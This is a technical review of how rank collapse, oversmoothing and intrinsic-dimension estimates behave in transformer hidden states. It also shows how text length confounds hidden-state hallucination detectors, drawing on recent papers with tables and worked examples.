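Alignment at this stage blocks learning. If all tokens are identical, any weighted average of them is the same vector, so changing the attention weights doesn't change the output. The gradient, which training uses to adjust a model's parameters, is then zero for the queries and keys that determine those weights. Noci and colleagues found that deeper German-to-English translation models started with more closely aligned tokens and had more trouble recovering.

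Collapse can also occur after training has begun. In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer decoder at a high learning rate, using the older "post-norm" design, which normalises after each addition. Most large models now normalise before each update. Early in training, the variance of the hidden states grew, the tokens aligned and training failed. Multiplying each update by a small enough factor, down to 1/24, reversed the growth in variance and the alignment in time. Rank collapse is therefore a hazard during training, but a model that has trained successfully has avoided it or recovered from it.

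### Trained models that do not collapse

In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) showed that whether transformers smooth out differences between tokens as depth increases depends on the weights. They analysed a simplified model with a skip connection and the same attention matrix and weights in every layer. Several papers had argued that this smoothing was inevitable.

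The three-token example shows how their argument works. Suppose the weights multiply each averaged value by w before the skip connection adds it to the token. Each layer then multiplies the shared part of the tokens by 1 + w and their differences by 1 + 0.4w. If w is 0.5, the factors are 1.5 and 1.2, so the differences shrink relative to the shared part. If w is −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so the differences grow relative to it. Without the skip connection, the factors are w and 0.4w, so the differences shrink relative to the shared part whether w is positive or negative.

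The analysis also shows that tokens can differ even when the rank is 1, because they can lie on the same line through the origin with different lengths or opposite signs. But the analysis describes infinitely deep models without MLPs or normalisation, so measurements on trained models matter more.

Those measurements are mixed. In four image models trained on ImageNet, tokens became more alike with depth, though RankMe stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In a smaller image model, tokens became less alike. In Crammed BERT, the only language model in the comparison, similarity went up and down from layer to layer. Its attention steps raised the average cosine similarity between tokens by 0.26, while normalisation lowered it by 0.27, which suggests that normalisation can counteract attention's effect.

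*OrthoRank* (2025) compared tokens across the layers of five modern decoders, all Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. As depth increased, tokens became more similar to the first token, the attention sink, but their similarity to the token at position 50 showed no consistent trend. If all tokens were converging, they should have become more similar to the token at position 50 too.

### Smoothing as a fault or as denoising

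Recent papers disagree on whether smoothing is harmful. *ParaFormer* (2025) treats it as a fault in transformers that classify the nodes of a graph. In models with one to five layers, accuracy was higher where the distance between embeddings was larger. But the paper regards transformers for text and images as relatively immune to smoothing, so its results are weak evidence about language models.

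Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, argues that tokens need some similarity to share information, and that this similarity is harmful only when the model can no longer tell them apart. Lee also claims that tokens are most distinct at the input and grow more alike with every layer. That is true of averaging on its own, but the small image model that Dovonon and colleagues measured is a counterexample for complete transformers.

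The best evidence that smoothing can help comes from *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026). Zhang and Papyan trained GPT-2-style models of 135 million to 1.45 billion parameters in which some attention heads output the difference between a token and its weighted average. This lets a model learn to move tokens directly towards or away from their averages. When all heads were changed this way, the largest model's prediction error fell from 0.6850 to 0.6790 bits per byte. Fewer directions also covered 99% of the variance among its token representations within a text.

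Zhang and Papyan draw on a distinction from research on graph networks. Averaging tokens together removes noise if the model should treat them alike, but otherwise it destroys information. In their language models, tokens followed by the same next word became easier to separate from the rest, which is consistent with noise removal. The new heads may have improved prediction in some other way, with the smoothing as a side effect. Even so, the result shows that a model can improve while its hidden states occupy fewer directions.

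### Telling the causes of a low rank apart

True convergence, one enormous token and a large shared mean can all produce an effective rank near 1. Three steps separate them:

1. Drop the first token.
2. Scale every remaining token to length 1.
3. Subtract the mean, and record how much of the total squared length is left.

The table shows the results of these steps for three invented texts of 100 tokens each. The first text is the earlier example, in which the first token is 100 times as long as each of the others. In the other two, every token has length 1 and combines a shared direction with a direction of its own. The token's own direction accounts for 10% of its squared length in one text and 0.0001% in the other.

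| Cause of the low rank | Effective rank, raw | After steps 1 and 2 | Squared length left after step 3 | Effective rank of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enormous token | 1.1 | 99 | 99% | 98 |
| Shared mean | 2.2 | 2.2 | 10% | 98 |
| True convergence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0001% | 98 |

The last column can be misleading because effective rank ignores overall size. After centring, even a fully collapsed text can appear to use 98 directions. Only the amount of squared length left after centring distinguishes a shared mean from convergence, and the difference is one of degree. If little is left, a linear probe can test whether the remaining differences still identify the tokens.

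Dropping only the first token is often not enough. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the leading direction's share of variance in the middle layer of several models. They pooled tokens from many texts and centred them, so a mean shared by all the texts cannot explain the high shares they found.

| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Without special markers either |
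|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and the standard Llama setup, the first token accounts for nearly all of the effect. In Pythia and Qwen-2.5 it accounts for very little, probably because massive activations also occur at other positions. A cut-off based on length is therefore safer than one based on position. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, excluding the 0.8% of tokens longer than five times the median lowered the share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Scaling all tokens to length 1 also deals with long tokens at any position.

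If the effective rank is still low after all three steps but much of the squared length remains, the tokens differ, but only along a few directions. An outlier dimension with widely varying values or repetitive text could cause this.

### What a low rank shows in a trained model

A low raw rank in a working language model cannot mean that its tokens' hidden states have become identical. If they were identical at any layer, every later attention step would average copies of one vector, every MLP would receive the same input, and the model would predict the same next word at every position. The hidden states could become nearly identical, since later layers could amplify small differences, but a low raw rank alone is not evidence that they do.

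Nor does the low rank come from depth alone. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the leading direction's share rose from 5% at the input to 93% by the fourth layer. In copies with random weights it stayed between about 4% and 5% at every layer. Training therefore creates the dominant direction. (Because they pooled many texts, this comparison could miss convergence within each text.)

The variance outside the leading direction can be tiny and still carry most of the content. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild hidden states from a small number of learned directions, on Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the leading direction. A reconstruction can therefore be almost perfect by total variance while missing a third of what distinguishes ordinary tokens.

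True collapse in a trained model has other symptoms. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes it in T-JEPA, a text encoder whose activations became small and nearly uniform across tokens and coordinates. The activations had low effective rank and cosine similarities close to the maximum, and the model did poorly when reused for other tasks. BERT's activations, by comparison, varied strongly from token to token. Low rank is good evidence of collapse when it persists after the long tokens are removed, almost nothing is left after subtracting the mean, and the model also performs badly.

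## Whether intrinsic-dimension estimates measure dimension

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) challenge the main evidence that the shape of hidden states reflects meaning. They argue that a network's layers cannot raise the true dimension of the data, so estimates that rise through the early layers must be measuring something else.

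### Why a layer cannot raise the true dimension

Their argument uses the pointwise dimension, which depends on how quickly the share of the data inside a small ball falls as the ball shrinks. Halving the radius halves the share if the data lie on a line and quarters it if they lie on a sheet. In general the share is roughly proportional to r^d, so the dimension at a point x is

d(x) = limit of log(share of data within r of x) / log r, as r goes to 0

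TwoNN, the Levina–Bickel estimator and GRIDE all aim at this quantity, and under standard assumptions they would reach it with unlimited data.

The argument also needs the idea of a Lipschitz function, one that never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor L:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

Linear maps, activation functions, skip connections and normalisation all have this property, and so does any chain of functions that have it.

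Now suppose that a share ρ^d of the inputs lies within a distance ρ of x. The layer sends all of them to within Lρ of f(x). A ball of radius r = Lρ around f(x) therefore holds a share of at least (r/L)^d, which gives

log(share) / log r ≤ d (1 − log L / log r)

As r shrinks, log r goes to minus infinity and the term containing L goes to zero, so the dimension after the layer is at most d. A layer can reduce the dimension, for example by squashing a sheet into a line, but cannot increase it.

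Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, kept the last-token hidden states, and averaged GRIDE estimates of intrinsic dimension at six scales. In all three models the estimates increased in the early layers. Researchers often treat such estimates as lower bounds, which could still be compared across layers if the bias were the same at each one. But if the true dimension can only fall across layers, a rising estimate means that the bias changes, so even the shape of the curve is unreliable.

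Data lying on several separate surfaces with different dimensions would not explain the rise in the estimates, because the theorem applies to each surface separately. In the image network ResNet-34, the estimates also rose when Schulte and Rügamer computed them for one category of object at a time.

### Text has dimension zero

Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the true dimension of a language model's hidden states is zero at every layer. A vocabulary is finite and every prompt has a finite length, so all possible prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so can the hidden states they produce at any layer. Each hidden state that can occur has some probability c above zero, so a ball around it holds at least a fraction c of the data however small the ball is. As the radius r shrinks to zero, the numerator in the definition stays at or above log c while log r goes to minus infinity,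 so the ratio goes to zero.

This proof doesn't need layers to be Lipschitz. But it would also give a dimension of zero for any digitally stored data, including images, so the formal definition is far from what researchers want to know. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because light varies continuously and pixels only approximate it, whereas no word lies halfway between two others. Even if we accept that distinction, a cloud of hidden states can look ten-dimensional at every distance that 10,000 samples can resolve. An estimate of 10 would then be correct for the cloud at those distances, even though its formal dimension is zero.

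### Attention and the last token

To compare layers, we have to set this result aside and treat token vectors as if they could vary continuously. The theorem then requires attention to be Lipschitz. Attention scores are products of two token vectors, so the effect of a small change grows with the size of the vectors, and no single L works for vectors of unlimited size. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge this, but note that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. Real models meet this condition because they have finite vocabularies and a maximum text length, and most also limit the size of each vector by normalising it before attention. Schulte and Rügamer's treatment of attention is therefore sound, although L may be very large.

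The choice of cloud is a bigger problem because the theorem concerns a layer's full input and output, while the measured clouds contain only the last token's vector. Attention updates that vector using all the earlier tokens. Schulte and Rügamer mention this dependence but do not consider what it means for the theorem.

Suppose the first token has a value a and the last token a value b, which vary independently, and a layer copies a into an unused coordinate of the last token. The last token's vector changes from (b, 0) to (b, a), so its point cloud grows from a line to a sheet. The pair (a, b) already had two dimensions, so this doesn't violate the theorem. The same problem affects the vision transformer results, which use only a summary token that starts out identical for every image.

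The dimension of last-token clouds can therefore rise from layer to layer, and one would expect it to as attention brings in context. Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum test for future estimators, that estimates should never increase from one layer to the next. This test could reject a correct estimator on last-token clouds.

The theorem does apply to their convolutional image networks, where they measured whole layers. The estimates rise there too, so an estimate from a limited sample can rise even when the true dimension does not.

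### Ratios of neighbour distances

The estimators depend only on ratios of neighbour distances. If a point's 32nd neighbour is 10 away and its 64th is 10.72 away, the number of neighbours doubles when the radius grows by a factor of 1.072, so the estimated dimension is log 2 / log 1.072, or about 10. Schulte and Rügamer found that the distances to nearer and farther neighbours both grow with depth, and by similar amounts in the early layers. Adding similar amounts to both distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimate, as the table shows.

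| Change | Nearer neighbour | Farther neighbour | Ratio | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10.72 | 1.072 | 10 |
| Add 10 to each distance | 20 | 20.72 | 1.036 | 20 |
| Double each distance | 20 | 21.44 | 1.072 | 10 |

In later layers, the farther neighbours move away slightly faster than the nearer ones, so the ratio grows and the estimate falls.

Schulte and Rügamer attribute the growing distances to the length of the hidden states, which increases with depth in much the same pattern as the distances. They rule out the number of coordinates, which is 4,096 at every layer, and cosine similarity, which stays near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

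Increasing the length of hidden states is not enough to raise the estimate, as the last row of the table shows. If every hidden state doubled in length, every distance would double and the estimate would stay at 10. The estimate rises only if the expansion adds similar amounts to the distances to near and far neighbours.

This would happen if each text's hidden state gained a component of its own, nearly perpendicular to those of the other texts. Components of length c add about 2c² to every squared distance. With c² = 150, the squared distances in the first row go from 100 and 114.9 to 400 and 414.9. The ratio of the distances falls to 1.018, and the estimate rises to about 38. Schulte and Rügamer similarly suggest that a model separates prompts by adding each prompt's specific context to its last token. If so, the estimate rises because the hidden states actually vary in more directions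 at that scale.

### What an estimate at a finite scale describes

A thread is one-dimensional. If we crumple a stretched thread into a ball and sample points so sparsely that the gaps between samples along the thread are much wider than the gaps between strands, most points' nearest neighbours will lie on other strands, in every direction. TwoNN then gives a dimension of about 3, which is the dimension of the region the ball fills. The thread's true dimension is still 1, because crumpling never moves two points farther apart in straight-line distance than they were on the stretched thread, so it is Lipschitz with L = 1.

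The theorem only weakly restricts behaviour at such scales. For data of dimension 5 and a layer with L = 1,000, the inequality above allows an apparent dimension of up to 10 at a radius of 0.001 times the cloud's overall size. The limit drops to 5.5 only at a radius of 10^−30 times that size.

More data cannot bring the estimators anywhere near that radius. In a 20-dimensional cloud, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million (2^20) times as many points, so a researcher with 10,000 texts would need about 10 billion. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated molecules. An estimate from a limited sample reflects only the directions that the sample can resolve, so it can be lower than the true dimension without contradicting it.

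An intrinsic-dimension estimate is best read as a measure of how quickly a point gains neighbours as distance increases, over the range of distances used. This rate can differ meaningfully between layers or kinds of text. But it is not a fixed property of a layer, because it depends on the sample size and k (the number of neighbours used) as well as the model.

### Bias when the true dimension is known

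The estimators also have large errors on artificial data with a known dimension. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of increasing dimension. TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew as the dimension increased. Embedding a 50-dimensional ball in a larger space made little difference.

*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) explains why the estimates are too low in high dimensions. There, a point's nearest neighbours are a sizeable fraction of the cloud's width away. A ball around the point that reaches them extends past the edge of the cloud, so widening it adds fewer points than the formula assumes. The next neighbour is then farther away than expected, which lowers the estimate.

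Noise has the opposite effect, especially when the estimate relies on the closest neighbours. On 24 test shapes, Huang and colleagues compared two versions of a method that combines neighbour distances with the angles between neighbours. With noise equal to 40% of the typical distance to the tenth neighbour, the version based on the first neighbour had an average error of 27.7%, and the version using GRIDE's more distant neighbours had 17.6%. On clean data the first-neighbour version was more accurate, with an error of 6.8% compared with 9.4%. A larger k is therefore safer for noisy data but somewhat less accurate on clean data.

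Differences in vector length can matter even more. Huang and colleagues generated 70-dimensional data and multiplied each point by a random factor, which leaves the dimension unchanged. The estimate based on distances and angles fell from 72 to 23, while an estimate based only on distances stayed at 71. They also applied two versions of the combined method to the same layers of four image networks. The versions differed in whether they counted a mismatch in the average angle, and one gave dimensions of 17 to 37 while the other gave 115 to 248. Nobody knows the true dimension of those layers, so an estimate such as 37 means little unless it is reported with the method that produced it.

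### Nouns, prepositions and the size of the vocabulary

The choice of words can change which word class has the higher estimated dimension, even with the same estimator, model and sample size. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. They cut off each four-sentence Wikipedia passage at a chosen word in the fourth sentence and kept that word's hidden state. With 10,000 passages per class, nouns had the higher estimate, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When each class had 25 words with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

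The explanation is that hidden states of the same word form a cluster, even when the contexts differ. If N passages divide equally among n words, each word has m = N/n passages, and each point has m − 1 others that end in the same word. At k = 128, where the estimate depends on the 64th and 128th neighbours, there are three cases:

- If m is more than 128, both neighbours can come from the same word's cluster. The estimate then describes how the hidden state of a single word varies with context.
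- If m is 64 or less, both neighbours must be other words, and the estimate describes how different words lie relative to one another.
- In between, the nearer neighbour can be the same word but the farther one cannot, so the estimate mixes the two.

The switch begins when m equals k, that is, when N/n = k. Rearranged, this gives

n = N / k

For 10,000 passages and k = 128, the switch begins at about 78 different words and is complete at about 156.

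This switch affected the first comparison. The nouns had about four passages per word on average and the prepositions about 230, so it compared the differences among nouns with the variation within individual prepositions. The matched comparison measured variation within words for both classes. It suggests that context changes a preposition's hidden state in more directions than a noun's, but it does not show which class occupies more dimensions as a whole.

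Osman and colleagues tested the formula on eleven samples, containing 1 to 10,000 different nouns, at six values of k from 16 to 512. The switch came where the formula predicts in all eight models. The same was true with the Levina–Bickel estimator and with a mixture of word classes. The assumption that words form clusters held almost exactly in the early and middle layers. In the last layers of the most varied samples, only 20% to 40% of the neighbours that could have been the same word actually were, which is still far above chance.

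Below the switch, adding nouns lowers the estimate because each word's cluster becomes sparser, while above it, doing so raises the estimate until it levels off. Researchers therefore can't correct for vocabulary by assuming that more varied text always has a higher dimension.

Ordinary text is harder to classify because some words are much more common than others. If "the" ends 5% of 10,000 texts, each of those 500 hidden states can have 128 neighbours from texts that also end in "the", while a word that ends only ten texts gives each of its hidden states at most nine such neighbours. The average over all texts then mixes variation within common words with differences between rare words.

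The peak in the middle layers appears on both sides of the switch, so it does not depend on a particular vocabulary size. But near the switch, a second, sharper peak appears in the late layers, where the clusters loosen and neighbours change from the same word to other words. Osman and colleagues regard this second peak as an artefact. It could account for some of the late peaks that Cheng and colleagues left unexplained, though nobody has tested this.

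### When local dimension and effective rank disagree

Schulte and Rügamer suggest that dimension estimates mostly reflect how evenly variance spreads over linear directions, which matrix entropy measures more directly. In their three language models, matrix entropy and the GRIDE dimension estimate both rise in the early layers and fall later. The two measures also agree similarly in image networks. The evidence is a comparison of plotted curves, and their similar shapes could be a coincidence.

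In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) report the opposite pattern. They studied how seven models represent the time scale of a sentence, such as whether a household should save "this afternoon" or "in five years". According to their summary, local dimension falls with depth in five of the seven models while effective rank rises. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the results.

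| | Schulte and Rügamer | Gupta and Shenk |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 10,000 Wikipedia prompts | Several thousand generated sentences, mostly of about 8 to 11 words |
| Cloud | Last tokens | Described as "token-level" |
| Local measure | GRIDE, averaged over six scales | TwoNN |
| Measure of spread | Matrix entropy, from squared singular values, centred | RankMe, from unsquared singular values, centring not stated |
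| Reported pattern | Both rise, then fall | Local dimension falls in five of seven models, RankMe rises |

The fall in local dimension is also less consistent than the summary suggests. For the sentences about the near future, the rank correlation between TwoNN and depth ranges from −0.83 in Qwen3-1.7B to +0.13 in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-14B is one of the five models counted as showing a fall, but its correlation is only −0.05. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the estimate is highest in the middle third of the layers, similar to the usual peak. The size of the rise in rank is unclear because the plot's caption describes the difference in effective rank between the two kinds of sentence.

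Gupta and Shenk's measures of spread also give conflicting results. The participation ratio starts high, drops to nearly 1 in the middle layers and recovers slightly at the end, while RankMe rises over the same layers. The participation ratio would be this low if the cloud includes first tokens with massive activations, which last-token clouds leave out. Matrix entropy, like the participation ratio, uses squared singular values, so on this data it would probably have followed the participation ratio instead of RankMe. The two studies may therefore conflict largely because of which tokens are in the cloud and whether the measure squares the singular values.

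Repetition in the texts is another likely factor. One set of 7,064 sentence openings contains only 711 different ones, and "The individual is" occurs 584 times. A decoder gives identical openings identical hidden states, apart from rounding errors, and TwoNN cannot use a nearest neighbour at distance zero. For these openings, the Qwen models have an estimated dimension of about 2 at every depth. Completing the sentences with activities that imply a time scale raises the estimate to between 12 and 14. Gupta and Shenk conclude that the time scale restores the missing dimensions, but the completions also make the texts less repetitive, which could raise the estimate regardless of their content.

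In a related result, sentences about the distant future had a higher local dimension in all seven models, by 0.30 to 1.38, when a fixed list of phrases such as "in a decade" gave the time scale. In the Qwen models, the gap shrank to about 0.06 when the reader had to infer the time scale from the activity. The gap may therefore come from the wording of the phrases rather than the time scale itself.

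The two kinds of measure can both be correct and still differ on a single cloud. For example, a cloud could consist of 1,000 short strands, each with many points on it, whose centres lie in 1,000 perpendicular directions at equal distances from the origin. Its local dimension is 1, because each point's neighbours are on its own strand, but its effective rank is about 1,000. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) also warns that intrinsic dimension and effective rank measure different properties and need not agree. Determining whether the two studies conflict would require computing all these measures on the same last-token clouds, for both sets of texts.

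### What a fair comparison must match and report

Suppose that a researcher wants to attribute a difference in dimension to grammar, meaning or the truth of an answer. The two groups of texts should then match in:

- the number of texts, after removing duplicates
- the number of different final tokens, and how often each one occurs
- text length
- the kind of cloud, the estimator and k

Matching k matters because researchers often choose it separately for each condition, and a difference in k can itself create a difference in estimated dimension. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* lists the k it selects for every model and training checkpoint, which is good practice but does not remove the problem. With 10,000 texts, raising k from 32 to 128 moves Osman and colleagues' switch from about 312 different words to 78. It is safer to show both groups over the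 whole range of k.

The report should also give the share of each point's neighbours that have the same final token, which shows whether the estimate describes variation within words or between them. Repeating the estimate on half and a quarter of the texts shows how much it depends on sample size. Running the estimator on artificial data with the same number of points and a known dimension gives an idea of its bias. Reporting effective rank and RankMe for the same points would show whether a difference is specific to local neighbourhoods.

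A last check is whether the result depends on the model's internal coordinates. Researchers can sometimes stretch some coordinates of the hidden states and adjust the next weights to compensate, which leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. Unlike a rotation, this changes the distances between hidden states, so it can shift a neighbour-based estimate even though the true dimension stays the same. If a modest stretch removes a difference between two groups of texts, that difference depends on how the model happens to scale its coordinates, and a claim about meaning should not rest on it.

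## What remains when text length is controlled

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and harder problems tend to get longer solutions. A measure that changes with the number of tokens will therefore partly separate right answers from wrong ones, even if it responds to nothing else. To find out whether it does respond to anything else, researchers can control for length by comparing texts of similar length or by subtracting the part of the score that length predicts.

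### How length enters the formulas

The LLM-Check hidden score averages the logarithms of a text's squared singular values. Centring a cloud of n tokens leaves at most n − 1 of these above zero, and each one equals n − 1 times the variance λ along its direction. The average over them is therefore

average of log σ² = log(n − 1) + average of log λ

If the variances stay the same, going from 100 to 400 tokens raises the score by log(399/99), or 1.39, about as much as doubling the length of every vector. But a longer text also adds new directions, most with little variance, which lowers the average. The score can therefore rise or fall with length.

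Other detectors, including EigenTrack, compare a cloud's eigenvalues with those that pure noise would produce. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives this reference curve. For n random vectors with D independent coordinates of variance 1, the non-zero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix lie roughly between

(1 − √(D/n))² and (1 + √(D/n))²

With 4,096 dimensions, the noise range for eigenvalues is 9 to 25 for a text of 256 tokens and 1 to 9 for a text of 1,024. An eigenvalue of 12 would therefore be noise in the shorter text but a clear signal in the longer one. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) point out in *Self-Attention as Transport* that features built on this comparison also depend on D/n, the ratio of dimensions to tokens. Using a window with a fixed number of tokens should remove the dependence on text length for texts longer than the window.

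The directness of a random path falls as 1/√n, from 0.10 at 100 steps to 0.05 at 400. The directness of real hidden-state paths may fall faster because they do not keep moving farther from where they started. If each hidden state were an independent draw from a fixed distribution, the first and last would be about one step apart however long the path was. Directness would then be about 1/n, or 0.01 at 100 steps and 0.0025 at 400.

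### Length alone as a detector

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well answer length alone identifies wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets, with five solved examples in each prompt. Another language model judged the answers, and refusals counted as wrong. The table gives each score's average AUROC over the three datasets and its correlation with answer length. Eigenscore measures how spread out the hidden states are across several sampled answers to the same question.

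| Score | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral | Correlation with length (Llama, Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.67 | 0.69 | – |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 | – |
| Effective rank | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.76, 0.80 |
| LLM-Check hidden score | 0.65 | 0.64 | −0.19, 0.31 |
| Eigenscore | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83, 0.89 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.44, 0.63 |

Counting tokens did about as well as effective rank and slightly better than the hidden score. Effective rank correlates strongly with length, as expected, because a cloud of n tokens can vary in at most n directions. The hidden score correlates weakly with length, and the correlation has opposite signs in the two models, which is consistent with a formula in which length has opposing effects on the score.

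Length can also bias the labels. Many earlier studies marked an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was below 0.3. In one of Janiak and colleagues' examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference answer is "1813". A full-sentence reply naming the author and the year is right, but only one of its 12 words matches the reference, so it scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination.

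With overlap labels and no solved examples in the prompt, length alone and effective rank each had an AUROC of 0.93 for Mistral on one dataset. With the language model's labels, the AUROC was 0.63 for length and 0.68 for effective rank. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences of each answer, which adds no information, and the AUROC under overlap labels rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after four repetitions. When length biases both a score and its labels, much of a high AUROC can come from that shared bias.

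Effective rank may still reflect more than text length, because two scores can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. To test this, a researcher has to compare answers of the same length.

### Comparing answers of the same length

The simplest way to control for length is to split the answers into groups by length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examines one dataset in which the hallucination rate rises from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, length has an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, so five groups remove most but not all of the length signal. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) goes further and matches hallucinated and sound answers within length bins, which lowers length's AUROC to between 0.50 and 0.53.

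Dahlem and colleagues combine grouping with subtraction in what they call length-controlled AUROC:

1. Sort the answers into bins by length.
2. In each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted score.
3. Compute the AUROC of these differences within each bin, so that each wrong answer is up against right answers of similar length.
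4. Average the bins, weighting each by its number of pairs of a wrong and a right answer.
5. If the result is below 0.5, reverse the sign of the score.

The method works poorly when right and wrong answers have very different lengths. A bin with 50 right and 50 wrong answers contributes 2,500 pairs, a bin with 99 wrong answers and one right answer contributes 99, and a bin with only wrong answers contributes none. On HaluEval, one of the three datasets that Dahlem and colleagues used, length alone has an AUROC of 0.96. If the lengths of right and wrong answers followed two equally wide bell curves with that much separation, five equal bins would put only about 7% of the pairs in the same bin, and more than half of those would be in the middle bin. The controlled AUROC would therefore mostly describe unusually long right answers and unusually short wrong ones.

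The last step also inflates the result, because it uses the labels of the same answers on which it tests the score. With 300 right and 300 wrong answers, an uninformative score would average about 0.52 instead of 0.50. More importantly, the step assumes that someone already knows whether high or low values indicate an error. Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that a working detector would need 50 to 100 labelled answers to set the direction. For their main measure, the direction was the same across length bins in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

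### What survives in hallucination detection

Dahlem and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2, Pythia-160M, BERT and Flan-T5. The models read answers supplied by the datasets instead of writing their own. The first row of the table gives the ordinary AUROC of length alone, and the other rows are length-controlled.

| Score | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone, before control | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
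| LLM-Check hidden score | 0.70–0.72 | 0.60–0.72 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Attention measures | 0.55–0.84 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.53–0.61 |
| EigenTrack features | 0.50–0.63 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.50–0.53 |

Controlling for text length lowered AUROCs by up to 0.28. The typical drop was about 0.09 for hidden-state scores and close to zero for the entropy of the model's output probabilities.

Dahlem and colleagues emphasise a signal from attention weights rather than hidden states, with controlled AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84. They treat each head's weights as a network of connections between tokens and calculate its conductance, which is low when the tokens split into groups with little attention between them. The AUROC range leaves out the weaker results, including everything on TruthfulQA. Hallucinated answers tend to have low conductance on HaluEval but high conductance on MedHallu, so a rule set on one dataset would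 tend to flag correct answers in the other.

In the second row, LLM-Check's hidden score kept an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.72 and was the best method, or tied for best, in 7 of the 11 combinations where it could be compared. Some of its signal therefore does not come from length. The TruthfulQA figures are the lowest but probably the most trustworthy, because length is only weakly related to correctness there and the correction has less to remove. Because the models only read these answers, the score may reflect how false answers are written rather than the model's uncertainty.

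EigenTrack's features did badly, but Dahlem and colleagues replaced its recurrent network with a linear classifier, so this is not a fair test of the original method. The trained detector in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) passed a length check. Its AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every quarter of the length range, though it fell to 0.865 on the longest tenth, which contained only 31 examples.

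### Directness and difficulty

Controlling for text length can reverse a finding as well as weaken it. Gjølbye and colleagues studied whether the path of hidden states changes with the difficulty of a problem. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models, assuming that a model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the problem's difficulty.

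They then compared six models trained for long reasoning with similar models trained only to follow instructions. Each model attempted each problem five times. For each model and layer, they fitted

directness = β₀ + β₁ log N + residual

where N is the number of tokens in the solution. The residual is positive if a path is straighter than its length predicts. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between this residual and difficulty.

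Before the correction for text length, harder problems had much less direct paths. In programming, the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73. After the correction, it was +0.41, so harder problems had more direct paths than expected for their text length. The table gives the corrected medians.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned baselines |
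|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two kinds of model differ clearly only in programming. In mathematics, neither shows much of an effect, and in satisfiability, both show one. Correctness does not fully explain the programming result, since the correlation was +0.40 among correct solutions alone, although it was only +0.10 among incorrect ones.

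The size of the effect depends on how length is corrected for. If directness falls as 1/√N, paths of 100, 400 and 1,600 steps have values of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. A straight line fitted to these values against log N predicts 0.096, 0.058 and 0.021, so the shortest and longest paths look straighter than expected and the middle one more crooked. If the hardest problems have the longest solutions, this error could create a link between difficulty and directness where none exists.

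Gjølbye and colleagues tried three other corrections. The first, fitting directness to 1/√N, would remove the error in this example. It gave nearly the same results as the original log N correction, with a rank agreement of 0.96. But if directness falls faster, for example as 1/N, both corrections leave the same kind of error. The second, fitting log directness to log N, works for any power of N, and its rank agreement with the original correction was −0.003. The third, comparing only problems with solutions of similar length, had an agreement of −0.62. They report that the gap between reasoning models and baselines in programming remains under all four corrections, but its size varies and the models' order is not stable.

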